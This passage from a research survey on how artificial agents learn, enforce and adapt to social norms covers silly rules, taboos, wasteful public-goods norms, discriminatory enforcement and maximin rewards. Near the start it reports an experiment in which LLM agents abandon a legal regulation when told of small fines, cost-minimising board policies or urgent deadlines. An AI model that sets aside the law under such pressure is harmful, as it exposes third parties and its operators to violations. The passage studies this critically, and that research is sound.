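| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 |

Across all wordings and fines, the models' compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. Telling the models about a small fine lowered compliance in seven of the twelve, even when the rule used the word "requires". Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which parents collected their children late more often after day-care centres introduced a fine. By contrast, a small risk of a penalty did not make people in the traffic-light task less likely to wait. Gemini's compliance returned to 100% when the fine was large and an audit was likely, as the size of the expected fine would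 predict.

News about other companies also changed compliance. With the informational wording and a small fine, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when the prompt included news that another company had been fined, and Gemini's rose from 12% to 80%. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the effect was statistically significant in only two models. Pressure from inside the company had larger effects. A board policy of minimising costs reduced compliance to between 0% and 4% in five models, whatever the fine. When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, every model's compliance fell to 9% or below with the informational wording and a small fine. Adding an instruction to obey the law regardless of what users asked restored full compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash.

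Each combination had at most 25 trials, so a single percentage could be off by about 10 points either way, but most of these shifts are much larger. Ten of the models were open-weight and the other two were lighter commercial ones, so the strongest current models might behave differently. The researchers changed the rule in the prompt only between conversations, so the study does not measure how fast a model adjusts.

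It does show that these models respond readily to what others do and want, even when the rule has not changed. A manager's permission is evidence of what the company now expects, but it does not repeal a state regulation. News of a fine gives the assistant information about enforcement, not about what the regulation requires. An agent that adapts to its group's expectations also needs to know whose expectations should take priority.

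The chieftain experiments of Sarkar and colleagues tested a related ability, which is finding the authority that a group obeys. Once an agent has found that authority, it can adapt quickly to a new announcement by following it. The agent takes much longer to adapt if the group turns to a different authority. For example, if each wrong prediction halves a chieftain's weight, and the first chieftain has been right for ten rounds while the second has been wrong in all of them, their weights are 1 and 1/1,024. If the villagers then start to follow the second, the first has to be wrong ten times before the two weights are equal. This case remains untested, because the villagers in the experiments never changed their allegiance.

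### A test that would compare the two kinds of reward

None of the experiments described so far both changes a group's norm partway through and compares agents with outcome-based rewards to agents with norm-compliance rewards. Clean Up with two kinds of waste would suit such a test, because the payoffs favour neither norm and the collective return falls while the group is divided between them.

Five of the seven players could be scripted residents, so the experimenter could control what they do and what they sanction. The other two would be learners, whose rewards would vary across runs: the environment's reward alone, inequity aversion, linear SVO, a written rule, a belief-weighted penalty, and the sanctioning reward with its classifier either frozen or still learning. All would use the same learning algorithm and keep learning after the switch. The experimenter would tune the reward weights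 beforehand and then keep them fixed. The written rule would need two versions, one edited at the switch and one left unchanged.

Once the learners had settled, the residents would start cleaning the other kind of waste and firing at anyone who cleaned the old kind. Further runs would separate the effects of changes in the residents' behavior, their sanctions and the payoffs. In one, the residents would change what they clean but never fire. In another, they would behave as before but start to sanction agents for entering a strip of land that the residents never use. In a third, only the payoffs would change.

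The sanctions should also come in two forms, one that takes points away and one that only leaves a visible mark. Even an agent with no social motive can learn to avoid losing points, so the norm-based agents might have no advantage if the test only uses sanctions that take points away. An inequity-averse agent should not respond to the mark alone, since it changes nobody's payoff. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner should not respond either when only the marks change, since it does not learn from sanctions.

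The experimenter would then measure three things:

- *Time to adjust.* This is the number of episodes until the learners follow the new norm as often as they followed the old one.
- *Losses meanwhile.* This is the total shortfall in collective return compared with identical groups that went through no switch.
- *False adjustments.* In runs without a switch, the residents would sometimes sanction the wrong act by mistake, and the experimenter would count how often a learner abandoned the norm as a result.

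The last measure matters because an agent that adjusts quickly is also more easily misled. Suppose one design takes 5 episodes to adjust and another takes 20, and each loses 100 points per episode until it does. After a real change, the first design loses 500 points and the second loses 2,000. If the first also makes two false adjustments in every 100 episodes and loses 500 points on each, it loses another 10 points per episode on average. The fast design then loses fewer points overall only if the norm really changes more often than once every 150 episodes. The experimenter should therefore run the test with both frequent and rare changes, and also vary how long the old norm lasts before the first switch, since some learners take longer to give up a long-standing norm.

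## Evidence on arbitrary, harmful and unjust norms

Agents that adapt to their group's expectations will also adapt to a bad norm, and the group may then keep a convention that every member would rather replace. In Allelopathic Harvest, for example, Vinitsky and colleagues found that some groups with the norm reward settled on blue berries, although half of the agents preferred red and half green. The researchers attribute this to the bandwagon effect, which can magnify an accidental early tendency to plant blue.

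A blue norm is worse for the group than a red one but better than no norm. Every agent earns 1 point from a blue berry. Half the agents earn 2 points from a red berry and the other half earn 1, an average of 1.5, so an all-blue field is worth a third less to the group than an all-red one. In an evenly mixed field, the average berry is worth 1.33 points, but berries ripen only a third as fast, so the all-blue field yields about 2.25 times as many points.

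Leaving blue is expensive. Each colour ripens in proportion to its share of the field, so if a share $x$ is red and the rest blue, the group's reward relative to an all-blue field is

$$1.5x^2 + (1-x)^2.$$

At half red, this is 0.625. It returns to 1 only when 80% of the field is red, so the group would have to replant most of the field at a loss before it gained anything. The first agents to plant red would also risk being hit by the beam.

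Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their design might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for modelling human societies, which have many such norms, but a reason for caution in other uses. They add that enforcing any norm takes effort, so even a harmless one may not be worth having.

### Why a group might benefit from pointless rules

Some arbitrary rules may help a group indirectly. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and "silly" if it does not, as with a dress code. People may still care deeply about silly rules.

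In the model, the members of a group all know its rules and rely on each other to punish violations. Members meet in pairs, and each meeting concerns one rule. One member is randomly assigned to be the potential victim and the other to be the bystander. A third party breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher, meaning a member who punishes violations. Punishers lose a small amount $c$ at every meeting to signal that they are punishers. With an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the third party complies and loses 1 if it does not. With a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses points. Membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Members do not know the true share of punishers, but they learn about it from each meeting, and they can leave the group at any time.

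Members can learn who punishes from meetings about silly rules, without putting a victim at risk. These meetings are held in addition to those about important rules, and make up a share $d$ of the total. If a member attends $1/\sqrt{1-d}$ meetings before deciding whether to stay, an average of only $\sqrt{1-d}$ of them concern an important rule. At $d = 0.99$, the member observes 10 bystanders and faces an average of 0.1 important rules. At $d = 0.9999$, it observes 100 and faces 0.01. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this argument to prove that, if signalling is free and $d$ is close to 1, members lose almost nothing by not knowing the share of punishers at the start.

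Silly rules can make a group collapse when punishers lose points by signalling. With 60% punishers, an important rule is worth 0.2 points on average to the victim. Each member is the victim half the time, so a meeting about an important rule is worth 0.1 points to a member. If signalling takes $c = 0.02$ points per meeting and there are no silly rules, a punisher loses 0.02 points for each meeting about an important rule. If nine in ten meetings concern silly rules, it loses 0.2, twice what it gains. In simulations of 1,000 groups of 100 members, groups with many silly rules collapsed at this value of $c$ when members already had a good idea of how many punishers there were.

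Silly rules helped groups survive when signalling was a small burden and members were unsure how many others would punish violations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated members who initially estimated that 60% of bystanders were punishers, but held that belief as weakly as if they had seen only two bystanders. Seeing one non-punisher lowered the estimate to 40%, whereas after 50 earlier observations it would have fallen only to 59%. About 75% of groups in which 90% of meetings involved silly rules lasted 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members left. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

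Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this faster collapse as adaptability. Here that means only that members learn more quickly whether their group enforces its rules, and the rules themselves never change.

### A taboo on a harmless berry

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, tested a similar idea with agents that learned everything from scratch. In each episode of 1,000 steps, eight agents from a population of twelve foraged among 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous. Eating it had no effect for 100 steps, after which every further berry earned the agent only 1 point. Agents saw only the colours of the berries, so they had to connect the lower reward with one of many berries eaten long before.

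Agents could also fire a beam that cost them 20 points and took 35 from the target. The researchers compared three conditions:

- *No taboo.* Agents had to discover the poison for themselves.
- *One taboo.* An agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others, though not in its own. Whoever hit it with the beam received 35 points, a net gain of 15.
- *Two taboos.* The same happened to an agent that ate one particular harmless berry.

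Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With a taboo, they first stopped firing at agents that had broken no rule, then got better at hitting rule-breakers, and only then began to eat fewer forbidden berries. Adding a second taboo sped up this sequence. Agents with two taboos spent less time poisoned throughout training, and once their violations started to fall, they fell faster and to a lower level, even though there were twice as many berries to avoid. Some groups with one taboo later went back to firing at innocent agents, but no group with two taboos did.

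The extra taboo probably helps because it gives agents more practice at finding and hitting offenders, a skill that is the same for both taboos. At first, agents eat berries almost at random, so two forbidden kinds in 24 produce about twice as many offenders as one. Consistent with this explanation, the benefit of the extra taboo tended to be larger with more players, and when more kinds of berry or a longer delay made the poison harder to identify. None of these trends was perfectly regular.

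Groups with two taboos earned a significantly higher collective return in the third and fourth tenths of training, but not at the end. The group loses 20 points for each justified hit and 55 for each hit on an innocent agent, so enforcing the extra rule lowers its return. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the 2022 journal version of this work, also concludes that apparently pointless rules can improve welfare indirectly, by teaching agents to enforce and comply with norms in general.

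This experiment gives stronger support to the idea that enforcement skills transfer between rules than to the idea that groups should adopt silly rules. The environment set the taboos, identified the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. Hitting an offender earned 15 points whichever berry was taboo, so the agents would have had the same incentive to enforce a taboo on the most nourishing berry.

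### People who enforce a wasteful norm

People also enforce norms that make their group poorer. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 232 students in Australia played a public goods game in groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, every player received 30 units of money and could contribute up to 20 to the group. Contributions make the group richer in an ordinary public goods game. In this one, each unit contributed returned either 0.25 to every member, which left the group no better off, or 0.2, which lost the group a fifth of what it contributed. In half of the groups, players could also punish another member by paying 1 unit to take 3 from them.

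At a return of 0.2, four players who each contribute 20 units end the round with 26 each, while four who contribute nothing keep 30 each. If only one player contributes nothing, that player ends with 42 and the others with 22. Punishment can make this free-riding unprofitable. If each of the other three pays 2 units to punish the free rider, it loses 18 and ends with 24, less than the 26 it would have earned by contributing. The threat of punishment can therefore keep everyone contributing and earning 26, even though they would each have 30 if nobody contributed.

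Punishment greatly increased contributions. At a return of 0.25, players contributed an average of 5.6 units per round with punishment and 1.6 without. At a return of 0.2, they contributed 3.4 with punishment and 0.7 without. Of the players who could punish, 72% did so at least once, and most of the punishment was by high contributors against low ones.

At a return of 0.2, players in groups with punishment earned 10.8 units less over the game than players in groups without it. This exactly equals the expected loss from their extra contributions, so it leaves out the cost of punishing. Abbink and colleagues also report that groups with punishment used an average of 39 units of it over the first 19 rounds. If each unit cost the punisher 1 and the target 3, punishment destroyed about 39 more units per player. The median group used only 12 units, so a few very punitive groups account for much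 of this loss.

In a second experiment, 115 other participants rated each possible contribution using Krupka and Weber's method, which pays raters for choosing the most common answer. They rated contributions above 5 as appropriate and those below 5 as inappropriate. More than half called contributing nothing "very inappropriate", even though it was the best choice for the group. Some raters first saw the record of a real group that could punish. The more punishment the record contained, the more strongly they condemned contributing nothing (a rank correlation of 0.67 among 30 raters). Punishment may have strengthened the norm, though groups that punished more could also have differed in how much they contributed.

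The players probably applied a familiar norm of fairness or generosity in a game where it did harm, because contributing is generous and a player who contributes nothing benefits at the others' expense. The results therefore do not show that people will enforce just any norm. Abbink and colleagues cannot rule out that some players would have punished out of personal moral conviction, whatever the group thought. Envy of free riders is another possible motive.

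*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* provides further evidence that people care about the content of a norm. If people punished only to enforce conformity, they would punish defectors less often when most players defect. The study tested this prediction in a Prisoner's Dilemma where participants could pay to punish their partners, and its results contradict the conformity explanation. An earlier experiment did find less punishment when defection was common, but it told participants about hypothetical rates of cooperation instead of letting them experience cooperation or defection. People may therefore resist some bad norms that an agent would enforce if its reward depended only on matching the group's sanctions.

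Approval can also sustain wasteful behavior. Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020), in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, used a similar inefficient public goods game and found that participants made more wasteful contributions when they could reward each other.

### Norms that people enforce without supporting

A norm can also survive even when many of the people enforcing it dislike it. *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* models people who prefer different behaviours. Both behaviours can coexist if people gain less from matching others than from doing what they like, but this coexistence may end if they start punishing one another. The study distinguishes sincere from hypocritical punishment.

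*The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) reports experiments on why people enforce norms they don't support. Participants judged wines or an academic text after learning a group's opinions. Those who went along with the group then publicly criticised a lone dissenter. In another experiment, observers saw such criticism as a sign of real conviction. People may therefore enforce a norm to appear sincere, which makes the norm look more popular than it is and puts more pressure on others to comply.

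An agent that learns from sanctions cannot detect insincere enforcement, because its record shows who fired at whom but not whether the agent that fired privately agreed with the norm. The norm reward can also produce insincere enforcers, since it gives an agent that prefers green berries a reward for firing at agents that plant them.

### How an agent could learn to discriminate

An unjust norm can lie in who gets punished as well as in what the group forbids. Suppose a group contains agents of two visible types, A and B, that behave in the same way, but the group fires at B agents three times as often. In 1,000 chances to fire, half of them at each type, it hits A agents 10 times and B agents 30 times. B agents are then 75% of those hit and 49% of those spared. Vinitsky and colleagues' training method gives equal weight to the two groups of events, so the classifier's estimate for a B agent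 is

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.49} \approx 60\%,$$

and its estimate for an A agent is about 33%. The classifier therefore labels B agents as disapproved, whatever they are doing. Every agent, including the B agents, now earns a bonus for firing at B agents and a penalty for firing at A agents.

More accurate inference makes this discrimination worse, because the agent learns exactly whom the group exempts. A crude learner might miss the difference between the types and treat them alike. A designer who checks only how well the agents predict sanctions will give the discriminating agents the higher score.

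Learning from behaviour has a related problem. Suppose B agents stay out of an orchard because they are afraid. If the candidate rules of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner include a ban on B agents entering, the learner assigns the ban a higher probability each time a B agent walks past an apple. In the earlier example of the neighbour's apple, ten such observations were enough for it to infer the rule. When the agents harmed by a rule obey it, their obedience counts as evidence for the rule, just as willing compliance would.

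A written ban on idleness that mentions no types would avoid the first problem, because it applies equally to everyone. An agent that learns from sanctions learns the rule as the group enforces it, which may be less fair than the rule the group would write down. But texts can also contain bad norms. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* points out that agents may learn norms from texts such as children's stories, and that stories from 10 or 20 years ago may reflect parenting norms that people have since abandoned. Robots that cannot discard such norms quickly may help perpetuate them.

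### Judging norms by their outcomes

One remedy is to add an outcome-based reward that discourages norms with bad results. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) argues that agents that learn from existing behaviour risk treating what people do as what they ought to do. Its RAWL·E agents use the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which gives priority to whoever is worst off.

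A RAWL·E agent compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after each action. It receives a bonus of 0.4 if the minimum rose, and a penalty of 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but did not. The agent adds this bonus or penalty to its ordinary reward and learns as usual. A separate module records its behaviour in if-then rules, and a rule counts as a norm once 90% of the agents share it.

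Woodgate and colleagues tested groups of four agents that gathered berries and could throw them to one another. In one game, each agent could harvest only its own allotment, and some allotments produced more than others. The table compares average results over 2,000 episodes for RAWL·E agents and otherwise similar agents without a maximin reward. Well-being measures how long an agent could survive on its health and the berries it carries.

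| | Without maximin | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 = equal) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |

The differences in well-being were statistically significant, but the differences in the last two rows were not. RAWL·E agents also used cooperative norms more, such as throwing a berry when they were healthy and a neighbour was doing badly. Agents in both groups received a reward of 0.5 for throwing a berry, so the maximin reward strengthened a behaviour that the game already encouraged.

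This experiment shows that an outcome-based reward can influence which norms a group develops. Every group started without norms, however, so the experiment does not show whether the reward would stop an agent from adopting an existing unjust norm.

Maximin did less well in a second experiment. *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) compared several principles in a berry game where some agents could collect only scarce colours. In its preliminary results, the worst-off agent ended with an average of 2.09 berries in maximin groups and 2.06 in selfish groups. Rewarding agents for equality raised this to 3.23 but gave the smallest group total, 65.8 berries compared with 79.5 for maximin. Agents that averaged the signals from three principles (maximin, equality and the total) came second on both measures, with 2.81 berries for the worst-off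 agent and a group total of 78.6.

Part of the difficulty may be that maximin depends only on the lowest value. If three agents have 5, 5 and 9 berries, giving a berry to the first leaves the minimum at 5 and earns no bonus. Comparing the minimum immediately before and after an action also misses delayed benefits, such as the apples that grow after an agent cleans the river in Clean Up.

### Which outcomes, and whose

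An outcome-based reward contains value judgements, so adding one replaces some of the group's values with the designer's. The designer has to choose what to measure and whom to count. Woodgate and colleagues' results, for example, look stronger for well-being than for berries eaten. The choice of whom to count can determine whether a reward encourages exclusion. Suppose five agents share 20 apples equally, and four of them then shut the fifth out and split the apples among themselves. A maximin reward, which depends on the smallest share, favours this exclusion if it counts only the four, because their smallest share rises from 4 apples to 5. If it counts all five, the smallest share falls to zero.

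The choice of principle also matters. The table shows three measures, calculated without punishment, for the version of Abbink and colleagues' game in which contributions waste money.

| | Total payoff | Lowest payoff | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 104 | 26 | 0 |
| One stops contributing | 108 | 22 | 20 |
| All four stop | 120 | 30 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the total will stop contributing, whatever the others do. The maximin term favours the last row over the first, but it penalises the first agent to stop, because the lowest payoff falls from 26 to 22. A term that penalises gaps also discourages that agent, and it treats all contributing and none contributing the same. Both terms can therefore help preserve the harmful norm that the designer wanted the agent to question, unless several agents change together. Maximising the total works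 better here, but in the Clean Up simulations it let a few agents do nearly all the work for no return.

As another remedy, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose that agents reason about a norm's purpose. Such an agent might drop the false rule against moving when the river is very dirty, since it achieves nothing, and keep the ban on overharvesting, since trees stripped bare stop producing apples. But some unjust norms have a purpose. Keeping B agents out of the orchard leaves more apples for the A agents, so the learner would still have to decide whose benefit counts.

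An agent may also fail to see the purpose of a useful norm. Köster and colleagues describe a custom in some Latin American communities of adding ash to the pot when cooking maize. People who follow it generally say they do so because it is traditional, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which helps prevent pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. An agent that ignored customs it could not justify would leave out the ash.

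A community may be entitled to keep a norm even if the norm has no hidden benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men smoke the feathers and use only dark ones, which does not seem to improve the arrows' performance. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An agent asked to make good arrows efficiently might skip these steps. But the Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, and the one man who uses them is mocked and does not socialise with the rest of the village. An agent that judged the practice by the time it takes would replace the community's values with its designer's.

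Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest a more limited use for the distinction between important and silly rules. When obeying every rule would require a large sacrifice, an agent should prioritize the important ones and compromise on the silly ones. It would not have to reject a norm merely because the norm seemed pointless.

A designer could also treat obeying a norm differently from enforcing it. For example, an agent could follow a dress code but refuse to punish others for breaking it, and it could refuse to fire at B agents without breaking any rule itself. This would keep the agent from adding to the harm, but it might also weaken useful norms. If people learn how well their group enforces its rules by watching who objects to violations, then many agents that never object would give them less evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this possibility for self-driving cars that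 ignore the silly rules of the road, and leave open whether it would make human groups less stable.
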